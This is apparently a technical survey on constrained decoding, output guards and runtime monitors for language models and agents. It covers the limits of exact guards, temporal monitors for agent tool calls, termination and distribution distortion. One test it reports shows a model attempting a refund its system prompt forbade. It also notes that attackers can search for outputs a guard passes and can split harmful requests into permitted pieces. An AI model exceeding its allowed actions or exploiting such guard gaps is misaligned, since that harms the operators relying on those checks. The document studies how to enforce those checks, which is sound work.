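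A grammar alone helped little with the formulas. One model wrote an English sentence, "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which the permissive grammar accepted as a series of function calls. In TypeScript, the grammar made results worse because it covered only a small part of the language and blocked other valid code. Mündler and colleagues' tool scored higher because it covers more of TypeScript. A run counted as a success if the program compiled, even if it didn't solve the task.

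ChopChop added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B takes about 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints. The model's earlier choices could also rule out code it would write later. In one program constrained only by the grammar, the model declared a variable as constant and later wrote code to change it. ChopChop would block the change but not the declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. In such conflicts, the model often filled the remaining space with whitespace or comments.

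### Asking a solver whether a program is safe

Type rules do not cover the values that variables take when a program runs. The C statement `*x = 16 / num;` is well typed, but its behaviour is undefined if `num` is zero or `x` is a null pointer. *AGDecode* blocks such code unless the earlier part of the program rules out both possibilities. It represents the unwritten parts of the program as holes, translates the prefix and the safety rules into logical formulas, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the holes can be filled safely.

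The paper proves that the method is sound and complete for an ideal solver that always answers. Real solvers sometimes run out of time. When this happens, AGDecode's conservative mode rejects the token and its speculative mode accepts it. Each later query covers the whole prefix, so a later success also verifies any tokens accepted without proof.

The experiments used the speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks. Between 22% and 25% of queries timed out at the five-second limit. The solver rejected invalid tokens in a median of one or two milliseconds, but typically took one to two seconds to confirm that a token was valid. Many timeouts came in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, for example, the solver has to consider every expression that starts with `i`, whereas the finished statement is simple to check. The paper therefore suggests verifying at the ends of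 statements and going back if a check fails.

The prototype could not backtrack over several tokens, so it could not recover when a later query rejected code it had already accepted. It also had trouble with unsafe uses of pointers. If the monitor blocks `arr[0]`, the model can keep `arr` and test whether it is null instead. But after the `*` in `*arr`, the model has to name a pointer already known to be safe, and there may be none. AGDecode also has no full memory model, so its guarantee covers only the listed errors, not memory safety in general.

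### Legal chess moves and valid proof steps

Exact enforcement is much easier when a program can list every legal next step. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, built a chess monitor that tracks the board, computes the legal moves and allows only tokens that begin or continue one of them. Nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters played the chess program Stockfish at five levels of difficulty, in 900 games without constraints and 900 with them.

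Without constraints, 897 of 900 chess games ended when the model attempted an illegal move, after about five moves on average. The other three ended in checkmate. With a monitor enforcing the rules, no model attempted an illegal move, but the models still did not play well, losing 898 games and drawing two.

Ma and Hu also constrained proofs in propositional logic, where every variable is true or false. The proofs use only the resolution rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The monitor stores all the statements proved so far and allows only text that spells out a new conclusion reached from them by resolution. The models had to prove that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes if each hole holds at most one, by deriving a contradiction from the claim that they can.

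With two holes, each model made 50 attempts. None succeeded without constraints, and all succeeded with them. This success may be only partly due to the models, because a fixed set of variables allows only finitely many different statements. If the monitor also forbids repeats, even randomly chosen steps must eventually reach the contradiction.

With three holes, the number of possible conclusions became unmanageable. The researchers then forced each statement to end as soon as it was a valid conclusion, and a model with seven billion parameters completed the proof. Its speed ranged from 24.7 tokens per second for a proof of 126 statements to 5.5 for a proof of 627.

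### Which policies a guard can enforce exactly

A guard is a program that reads a prompt and a finished output and then blocks or passes the output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a guard can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They define a policy as the set of forbidden outputs, and a policy is decidable if some algorithm can tell for every string whether it is forbidden. For a model that can produce every finite string, they prove that:

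- an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, and
- if the policy is undecidable, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is an exact guard. To prove the converse, suppose that an exact guard exists and we want to know whether a string w is forbidden. We run the model with every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until it produces w. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. We then run the guard on w and the prompt that led to it. Its output settles whether w is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

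For the second claim, suppose a guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks only finitely many permitted ones. We could store those exceptions in a list. The guard and the list together would then decide the policy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is undecidable.

The proof applies to any guard that is an algorithm, so using a more capable language model as the guard does not remove the limit. A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, but a policy against every program that would ever delete a file is undecidable, by an argument like the one for Rice's theorem. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is also undecidable.

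A guard has an advantage over a mask because it can wait for the whole output. The earlier rule about a program that halts within n steps has an exact guard, which runs the program for n steps, but no exact mask.

The theorem does not apply to a model with a length cap. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so a table of the forbidden ones would be an exact guard. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every cap.

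The theorem also puts no lower bound on the average error. Whatever the pattern of use, some finite list covers more than 99% of the outputs that users receive. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on this list lets no forbidden output through and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Someone would still have to determine which outputs on the list are permitted. If a guard lets some forbidden outputs through, a low average error gives little protection against an attacker who searches for them.

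### Watching actions instead of judging text

No guard can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a file. A monitor that watches the program run only has to recognise the delete command when the program is about to execute it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact for any fixed set of forbidden actions, meaning that it prevents every one of them and never stops a program that would not have performed one. This result requires the monitor to see every action and be able to stop it.

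This advantage disappears if the harm lies in the content an action delivers. A monitor can easily block all emails, but to block only harmful ones it has to evaluate their text, so the theorem about guards applies again.

Agents act by writing tool calls, such as a request to look up an order. Many rules for agents concern the sequence of these calls, so a monitor can enforce them by keeping a record of past calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this. One of its rules for a shop's customer service agent is that the agent may read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

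When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether the result satisfies the rules. If it does not, the model has to try again. Open-weight models can resume from an earlier point in the call, while commercial models have to generate a new response. After a set number of failures, Agent-C issues a harmless call that records an error, so the model never executes a forbidden call just because it has run out of attempts.

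In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. The system prompt prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

The table shows results on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

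| Model | Policy followed, no guardrail | Policy followed, Agent-C | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The design guarantees the 100% figures as long as the formal rules express the policy correctly. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because a monitor that blocked every call would also score 100%. On average, open-weight models followed the policy in 38% of cases without a guardrail, 74% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, and 82% with AgentSpec, an earlier rule checker.

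*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents whose code a language model writes. Every model call in the agent's program has a contract that its output must satisfy. If the output breaks the contract, the program samples again, and if the attempts run out, it uses a fallback that a verifier has already approved. The verifier proves that the whole program meets its specification for any output the contracts allow. As with a mask, developers can retrain the model without redoing the proof.

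Banerjee and colleagues used Agent-C's checker in the contracts for the airline tasks in a later version of the benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, their agent broke no rules but passed only 52.6% of the tasks. That was still more than Agent-C achieved with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What a formal rule leaves out of "harmless"

Even simple policies can lose part of their meaning when they are formalized. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The formal condition that Kamath and colleagues print for this rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", so some other part of the system has to check whose card it is. The rule about looking up customers by email gives access to anyone who knows a customer's address and order number. In both cases, the monitor can enforce the written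 rule perfectly and still allow what the shop wanted to prevent.

"Harmless" is much harder to formalise, because the same text can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. A person could also ask for dangerous instructions in parts that are each permitted on their own. Amer and colleagues exclude these combined attacks from their analysis, and a rule that checks each output separately does not cover them.

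Making the rule stricter can also cause harm. A filter might withhold a warning, or a security tool might hide the unfamiliar technique that a defender needs in order to recognise an attack. Amer and colleagues present these as possibilities, not observed failures, but argue that a safety case has to count harm from blocked outputs as well as from permitted ones. For requirements defined by meaning or effect, they recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker, and naming who reviews the mistakes.

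## Whether enforcement can guarantee that generation finishes

The induction behind constrained decoding shows that every finished output is valid, but not that the model will finish. Suppose a model working under a JSON grammar has written `{"summary":"The patient`. The mask blocks the end token because the string and the object are still open. It allows a closing quotation mark, but it also allows almost any other character, however long the string gets. The model may therefore never finish, even though a valid ending is possible at every step.

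Whether enforcement can guarantee that generation finishes depends mainly on whether the output has a length limit. With a limit, a suitable mask can guarantee a complete output. Without one, it depends on the model's probabilities, the decoding rule and the grammar.

### The half of the requirement that a mask enforces

The proof by Alpern and Schneider that every requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property shows which of the two a mask covers. For "the output is a complete JSON object", they are:

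- **The safety half** is the strictest safety property that all complete objects satisfy. Here it is "every prefix is viable".
- **The liveness half** excludes only the runs that stay viable forever without finishing.

A run satisfies both halves exactly when it produces a complete object. The liveness half meets the definition of a liveness property because every prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies it. A viable prefix can be extended to a complete object, and any continuation of a nonviable prefix satisfies the liveness half, which excludes only runs whose prefixes are all viable.

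An exact mask enforces only the safety half. Alpern and Schneider describe the same split in computer programs as partial correctness, meaning the program never stops with a wrong result, and termination. Constrained decoding guarantees partial correctness but not termination.

A more sophisticated monitor could not detect the endless summary either. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) prove in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that monitoring only the safety part of a requirement gives every negative verdict that monitoring the full requirement would. A monitor that checks only viability therefore rejects a prefix exactly when no continuation could meet the full requirement, and the endless summary can always be continued in a way that meets it.

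### What a monitor can do about the other half

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule, and showed that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information about future steps, and the program might halt at any moment, so every prefix it allows must itself be acceptable. The monitor must also detect each violation after finitely many steps. In one of the paper's examples, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

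A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, just as a length cap does for text. Schneider's monitor can enforce "nobody waits more than N steps for a resource" by stopping the program in time. It cannot enforce a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Similarly, a monitor can enforce a limit of 1,000 tokens, but whether a model answers within ten seconds also depends on the hardware.

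When the output is JSON, the monitor must ensure that the object is complete before the token limit, because a truncated object is invalid. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and three brackets are still open after token 999, the one remaining token may not be able to close them all, so the monitor has to start steering the output earlier.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), also let monitors hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can hide everything the program does until the whole sequence is valid, and release it all at once. Ligatti and colleagues prove that these monitors can enforce renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and an algorithm can check each finite sequence. In a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are.

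The rule that the output must be either empty or one complete JSON object is a renewal property if nothing may follow the closing brace. Every endless run breaks the rule, and at most two of its prefixes, the empty one and a complete object, satisfy it. A server could therefore hold back the text until the object is complete. The user would never receive a partial object, but might wait forever for output.

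These monitors cannot enforce termination alone, because Ligatti and colleagues require that a monitor not change a valid run. If every finite text is acceptable, the monitor must eventually output each token, so an endless run gives endless output. A monitor that closes every object still open after 1,000 tokens always finishes, but it also changes an object that would have closed by itself at token 1,500, so it enforces a different rule that includes a length limit.

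A monitor that cannot force generation to finish might still report whether it will. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) calls a property monitorable if, after any prefix, some continuation would settle whether the property holds. "The object eventually closes" is monitorable because the closing brace settles it. But the monitor can only report success, since no prefix can show that the object will never close. "Every request is eventually answered", a natural rule for an agent that never shuts down, is not monitorable because another request can always follow.

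A numerical limit lets a monitor detect when generation fails to finish in time. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) gives the example of a system's longest response time. A monitor can refute the claim that no response takes more than v ticks as soon as one response takes longer. Similarly, it can refute the claim that the object closes within 1,000 tokens, but it can never refute the claim that the object eventually closes.

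### When the end token is certain to come

If nothing forces an ending, the model's own probabilities decide whether one comes. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the exact condition. Let p_t be the probability that step t produces the end token, given that no earlier step did. This is an average over all the prefixes the model might have written by then, weighted by their probabilities. Generation ends with probability one exactly when

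p_t = 1 for some t, or p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … = ∞.

The chance that generation is still running after n steps is the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the product is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)), which shrinks to zero as n grows if the sum of all the p_t is infinite. If that sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining terms add up to less than one half, so a run that reaches this step has a better than even chance of never ending. Some runs reach it because no p_t equals 1.

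The table applies the condition to four patterns, counting steps from t = 1:

| Probability of the end token at step t | Sum over all steps | Chance of ever ending | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 1 | Infinite |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.645 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| 1/(e^(t−1) + 1) | 0.964 | 0.702 | Infinite |

If the probability of stopping is 0.001 at every step, generation is certain to end, but about 37% of runs last longer than 1,000 steps. If the probability at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1). This chance goes to zero, so every run ends, but it falls so slowly that the average length is infinite. If the probability at step t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of still running after n steps is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which never falls below one half.

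The last row comes from a tiny recurrent network that Du and colleagues construct. Its memory grows by one at each step, and the end token's score falls further behind the rest. Although the end token always has a positive probability, almost 30% of runs never end.

Because p_t is an average over prefixes, it depends on which runs survive. In the coin example of Cotterell and colleagues, only runs of tails can end, so runs of heads make up a growing share of the surviving runs. The average therefore falls from 1/4 at the second step to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18 at the next three. Its sum over all steps is finite, which is consistent with half of all runs going on forever.

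### What softmax guarantees for a transformer

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer of fixed depth with a softmax output finishes generating with probability one. Their proof uses the kind of bound that was too loose to exclude a forbidden token. The final hidden vector stays within a bounded region however long the context becomes, so the softmax probability of the end token never falls below some ε > 0. The chance that generation is still running after n steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, and the average length is at most 1/ε.

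Recurrent networks have the same guarantee if their activations are bounded. If they are not, the guarantee can fail, as it does with the growing memory in the table's last row.

The guarantee gives little information about output length in practice because ε can be extremely small. If the end token can score 30 points below each of 100,000 other tokens, the bound on the average length is about 10^18 tokens.

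Greedy and truncated decoding lose even this guarantee, because they can give the end token a probability of zero. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that always starts with a and then follows these probabilities:

| Last letter | Next is a | Next is b | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ordinary sampling ends with probability one, after ten letters on average. Greedy decoding writes "a" forever. Top-p sampling with p = 0.85 also never ends, because it drops the end token after either letter. It keeps both letters after an "a" and only "b" after a "b".

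Welleck and colleagues had raised the problem for recurrent models in 2020, calling it incomplete decoding. Their condition for guaranteed termination required the end token's probability to stay above a fixed positive constant. Du and colleagues' condition is more general because it also covers probabilities that shrink slowly, such as 1/(t + 1). But their proof for transformers still relies on softmax giving every token a nonzero probability, and they note that it does not apply to output functions that can produce exact zeros. By the halting argument, no algorithm can decide in every case whether greedy decoding without a length cap will produce the end token.

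A mask also produces exact zeros, since it blocks the end token while an object is open. Softmax sampling still finishes with probability one if the format limits nesting depth. Any viable prefix can then be completed in at most m tokens, for some fixed m. By the bounded-region argument, each of these tokens has a probability of at least ε, and masking only raises the probabilities of allowed tokens. The chance of finishing within the next m tokens is therefore always at least ε^m. The open summary eventually closes with probability one under plain softmax sampling, but under top-k sampling it can stay open forever if the quotation mark never ranks among the k most likely allowed tokens.

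### A grammar that can grow forever

With unlimited nesting, a masked model may run forever even under softmax sampling. Consider a grammar with a single placeholder, S, and two rules:

```
S → a S S
S → b
```

Generation starts with a single placeholder, S. Each step replaces the leftmost S with either aSS or b. The shortest valid outputs are b, abb, aabbb and ababb. As long as an S remains, the mask allows both letters and blocks the end token.

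Suppose the model chooses a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Let q be the chance that one placeholder is eventually used up. Either the model writes b, or it writes a and both new placeholders have to be used up, so

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The chance of finishing within a given nesting depth starts at zero and rises with the depth toward the smaller solution. Generation therefore finishes with probability 2/3 and otherwise runs forever.

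This does not contradict the theorem about softmax transformers. A transformer whose scores never change could produce these probabilities, and without a mask it would eventually generate the end token. The mask removes that token while placeholders remain, so it can turn a model that always finishes into one that sometimes does not, even though the mask is both sound and complete.

The outcome depends on whether the number of placeholders tends to rise or fall. If a has probability 0.6, each token adds 0.2 placeholders on average. If a has probability 0.4, each token removes 0.2 on average, so generation ends with probability one, after an average of five tokens. In that second case, the number of placeholders serves as the decreasing quantity in a liveness proof, although it falls only on average. To prove in this way that a real model finishes, a verifier would have to show a similar decrease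 after every prefix, which again requires analysing the weights over contexts of every length.

Older work on grammars whose rules have probabilities offers some reassurance. According to Du and colleagues, Chi proved in 1999 that such a grammar always terminates if its probabilities are the ones that best fit a set of finite examples. But that result concerns rule probabilities, and a masked transformer gets its probabilities from a network that may never have been trained on the grammar.

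### Masks that count the remaining tokens

A length limit makes the problem tractable, but *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary mask checks only whether a prefix can still be completed, not whether the remaining tokens are enough to complete it. The paper's comparison of decoding methods lists Guidance, Outlines, SynCode, XGrammar and GreatGramma among those that do not track how many tokens remain.

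The remedy is to compute the distance from each prefix, which is the smallest number of tokens that would complete it. If K tokens are left, the mask allows a token only if the distance afterwards is at most K − 1. For the grammar above, the distance is simply the number of placeholders, because each one needs at least a b. The table shows a budget of seven tokens and a model that writes a whenever it can:

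| Tokens left | Placeholders | Allowed | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | a or b | a |
| 6 | 2 | a or b | a |
| 5 | 3 | a or b | a |
| 4 | 4 | b | b |
| 3 | 3 | b | b |
| 2 | 2 | b | b |
| 1 | 1 | b | b |

The output, aaabbbb, is valid and uses the whole budget. The invariant is now "the distance is no greater than the number of tokens left":

1. **Initiation.** The shortest valid output fits within the budget.
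2. **Consecution.** The mask allows only tokens that preserve the invariant, and it always allows at least one, because the first token of a shortest completion passes the test.
3. **The property.** When no tokens are left, the distance is zero, so the output is complete.

The budget falls by one at every step and cannot fall forever, so generation must finish. Ordinary masking lacks this well-foundedness argument. As with ordinary masks, the proof holds for any model, provided that the decoder applies the mask before any truncation.

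The distance is easy to compute for a finite automaton. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) stores the shortest valid ending for every state in advance. Asadulaev proves that every output is then valid under any length limit that some valid output could meet, and that no less restrictive mask gives this guarantee.

A grammar with nesting has infinitely many possible parser stacks, so a table cannot list them all. Collura and colleagues first find the fewest tokens that can spell each terminal, then compute distances for stacks up to a chosen height. When they cannot find the exact distance, they use an estimate that is never too low. Their decoder follows several candidate outputs at once, and they prove that it returns a valid one whenever the estimated distance at the start fits the budget. The decoder may discard some outputs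 that would have fit. An earlier system, TruncProof, also tracks the budget but handles only LL(1) grammars, a narrower class.

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) does not need a shortest completion. Its decoder builds a graph and always keeps one complete, verified ending that fits the budget. It switches to another ending only if the model ranks a different next token higher and the decoder has verified an ending that starts with that token. If the search for alternatives fails, the decoder follows the ending it has. A weak search can therefore exclude a higher-ranked token, but it cannot leave the output unfinished. This approach could suit rules about meaning, where computing an exact mask may take too long.

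A budget makes exact masks possible in principle for some rules that otherwise have none, such as the earlier rule about a program that halts within n steps. Because only finitely many completions fit the budget, a monitor could check each one, although there would usually be far too many to check in practice.

### The price of finishing on time

Asadulaev tested the budget rule under tight token limits, with small Qwen3.5 models on a laptop. All 90 outputs were valid with the rule, compared with three of 90 without it. Because the limits were deliberately tight, the test does not show how often ordinary requests run out of tokens. It also did not measure the quality of the outputs beyond their validity.

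Collura and colleagues found that the performance of ordinary masking can level off as the token limit rises, because a decoder with no measure of its distance to a complete output may use the extra tokens to open new structures instead of closing old ones.

A budget mask can guarantee a valid ending but not a sensible one. If the budget is about to run out while the model is writing `{"summary":"The patient`, the mask forces the model to close the string and the object there. The result is valid JSON containing half a sentence. Without the budget rule, a parser would have rejected the unfinished object and the developer would have known that something was missing, but with the rule, the receiving program gets no such warning. Similarly, if a schema allows an empty list of findings, `[]` may be the only list that fits in the remaining budget, and a reader could take it to mean there was nothing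 to report.

The least restrictive mask makes this worse in one respect, because it changes nothing until the budget is nearly gone and then leaves the model very little choice. Stopping the model earlier to keep a fixed number of tokens in reserve also works poorly. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* explains that the number of tokens needed depends on the state of the output, so a fixed reserve can be too small to finish the output or so large that it cuts the model off too soon. Collura and colleagues instead raise the scores of some tokens that lead toward completion, with larger increases as the number of tokens needed to finish approaches the remaining budget. This gives the model more time to finish but overrides its preferences earlier.

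When a model reasons in free text before answering, a grammar for the answer does not constrain the reasoning. If the model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit, it never begins the JSON object. The decoder can prevent this by ending the reasoning while the shortest valid answer still fits. It then always returns an answer, but if the reasoning was repetitive, the answer may be little better than a guess.

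### What remains to be measured

When output length is limited, an exact mask that tracks how many tokens are left guarantees that generation finishes with a valid output, as long as the shortest valid output fits within the limit. It is still uncertain how often this guarantee matters and how useful the outputs are when the mask forces them to end.

A useful test would give the same model the same requests at several token limits, with and without the budget rule, and grade both content and format. It should record how many tokens the rule changed, since adding a final brace is very different from losing half the fields. It should also distinguish outputs that needed more room from those that had begun to repeat themselves, and count loops in the reasoning separately from loops in the answer. If most unfinished outputs only needed more room, a higher limit would help as much as a better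 mask. If most were loops, the budget rule would mainly turn visible failures into valid objects with poor content, and developers would need a separate signal that the mask had forced the ending.

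## How far masking distorts the model's distribution

A mask can guarantee valid output and still change how often each valid output appears. Suppose a model starts with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. After A, only 1% of the model's continuations are valid, while after B all of them are. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask allows both, and the masked model still chooses A 90% of the time.

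If the model instead generates freely and a developer discards the invalid outputs, only about 8% of the remaining outputs start with A. Of all runs, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% start with A and are valid, and 10% start with B and are valid, so A's share of the valid outputs is 0.009/0.109.

Masking rescales token probabilities at every step, while discarding invalid outputs rescales the probabilities of whole outputs once, which gives the model's distribution conditional on the output being valid. If one valid output is twice as probable as another under the model, discarding preserves that ratio, but masking may not.

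In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1. Without constraints, the model complied about 90% of the time. When a mask enforced a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1, the rate fell to 30%. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the mask forces it to write 00000.

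### Why the exact correction depends on the future

To sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time, a decoder needs the future validity of each token. This is the probability c(v) that the model, generating without a mask after token v, would produce a valid output. If p(v) is the model's probability for v, the correct probability is

p(v) · c(v) / Σ p(u) · c(u),

where the sum runs over all allowed tokens u. Masking replaces c with 1 for every allowed token. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, point out that masking gives the right probabilities at a step exactly when c is the same for all the allowed tokens. A rule against printing a password comes close to this, because almost any allowed token leaves the model very likely to obey the rule. The example with A and B is far from it, since c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B.

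Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, if P ≠ NP, there is a language model and a rule, both computable in polynomial time, whose conditional distribution cannot be matched exactly by any autoregressive model with polynomial-time next-token probabilities. P ≠ NP is the assumption that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no polynomial-time algorithm.

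In the proof, the model writes an instance of an NP-hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts only correct solutions. A model with the conditional distribution would give an instance a positive probability exactly when it has a solution. Multiplying the next-token probabilities of the instance's tokens would therefore solve the NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

The theorem leaves open whether an efficient model could come very close. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study approximation without requiring that a sampler be able to compute its own probabilities. Building on earlier work, they prove that an efficient sampler that sees only the text so far can closely approximate a distribution if and only if the distribution's "next-block pseudoentropy gap" is small. This gap is how much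 more unpredictable the next token can look to an efficient algorithm than it really is, added up over all positions. They measure the sampler's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Suppose a model writes random digits for three numbers, N, p and q, and the rule requires p and q to be primes whose product is N. A program that can write in any order could choose p and q first and then multiply them, but a decoder that writes N first has to factor it before it can continue. More generally, Arnon and colleagues show that some distributions are easy to sample in any order but hard to sample token by token, provided there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography relies on the existence of these functions, but nobody has proved it. A few bits of hidden memory don't help much, because a sampler without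 memory can imitate one with k bits if its size grows roughly as 2^k.

Ordinary output formats don't require a model to factor numbers, and in both constructions even an exact mask is hard to compute. But future validity can be hard to compute even when the mask is easy. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. This holds even for a model that chooses every letter uniformly at random, because the number of strings of a given length that the grammar allows can be calculated from the model's future validity, and counting those strings is #P-hard.

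When the grammar and the model are both simple, a program can combine the probabilities of many continuations that share a parser state. Park and colleagues explain that this fails for a neural network such as a transformer, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it.

### How large the gap can be

Nie and colleagues measure the gap with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. In the example with A and B, it is 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82.

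In one test, Qwen3-8B generated strings of nested brackets with at most 16 characters and three levels of nesting. The distance between the masked distribution and the model's own distribution conditioned on valid strings was 0.996. But without a mask the model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts, so few developers would use it for this task. On small sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The distance can be large for JSON too, although real schemas usually allow far more outputs.

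The distortion can also change the length and structure of the output. With a toy model on the same bracket task, masked strings were more deeply nested and averaged 5.9 characters, compared with 2.8 under the conditional distribution.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, doesn't correct the distortion that masking causes. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them so that the output follows the large model's distribution. If that distribution is masked, the output follows the masked distribution, as Nie and colleagues confirmed in 33 combinations of model and grammar.

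### Sampling until the output is valid

Rejection sampling generates complete outputs without a mask until one is valid, which gives exactly the conditional distribution. If a fraction Z of the model's outputs are valid, it takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about nine in the example with A and B but ten million for Qwen3-8B on brackets. Rejection sampling doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because it has no limit on its running time.

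Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by first training a second model to imitate the conditional distribution, then rejecting that model's invalid outputs. Their method, GUARD, satisfies the equation

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate),

where g is the conditional distribution, a′ is the trained model and g′ is the distribution of the outputs that GUARD returns. Neither term on the right can be negative. Training a′ to be closer to g therefore lowers the limit on both the remaining distortion and the number of rejected outputs. But if a′ is imperfect, drawing more samples from it doesn't remove the distortion.

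### Learning future validity from earlier samples

The algorithm that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, called ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and improves with each output for the same prompt:

1. Assume that every viable prefix has a future validity of 1.
2. Generate an output, using the current estimates in place of c.
3. Work backwards through the output. At each prefix, multiply each next token's probability by its estimated future validity, counting forbidden tokens as 0, and add up the results to get the new estimate.
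4. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose that in the example with A and B, the only valid token after A has probability 0.01 and completes the output. After one run through A, the estimate for A falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next run uses the right probabilities. In general, the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows, provided that the unconstrained model finishes with probability one.

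With Mistral-7B on one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking. But ASAp can converge very slowly. On another problem, it was still far from the conditional distribution after 2,000 samples and produced 69 correct programs, compared with 363 under masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, so it slows down when the model can make many kinds of errors. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls ASAp inefficient in practice for the same reason.

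### Running several copies and reweighting them

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several outputs in parallel, called particles, and shifts effort towards the more promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to controlling language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. Each step has three parts:

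1. **Extend.** Add a token to every unfinished particle under the mask.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before masking.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.

In the example, a typical draw of ten particles has nine that start with A and one that starts with B. The mask keeps only 1% of the probability after A, so each A particle has weight 0.01 and the B particle has weight 1. A then has 0.09 of the total weight of 1.09, which is the correct 8%. But in 35% of draws no particle starts with B, and reweighting cannot recover an output that no particle contains. Averaged over all draws, the method returns A about 39% of the time with ten particles and 10% with fifty, and it reaches 8% only in the limit of infinitely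 many particles.

Loula and colleagues found that reweighting with ten particles to correct the distortion raised the share of correct database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, but made no significant difference on a task of inferring an agent's goals. Additional checks during generation, such as running the unfinished program, usually helped more. The researchers suggest that masking may distort the model's distribution less on these tasks than in ordinary prose.

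Computing the weights requires the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is slow to calculate if the monitor has to test every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead draws candidate tokens and rejects the forbidden ones. On its own, redrawing a rejected token gives the same distribution as masking, so the method still needs weights to correct the distortion. It estimates these weights from the draws.

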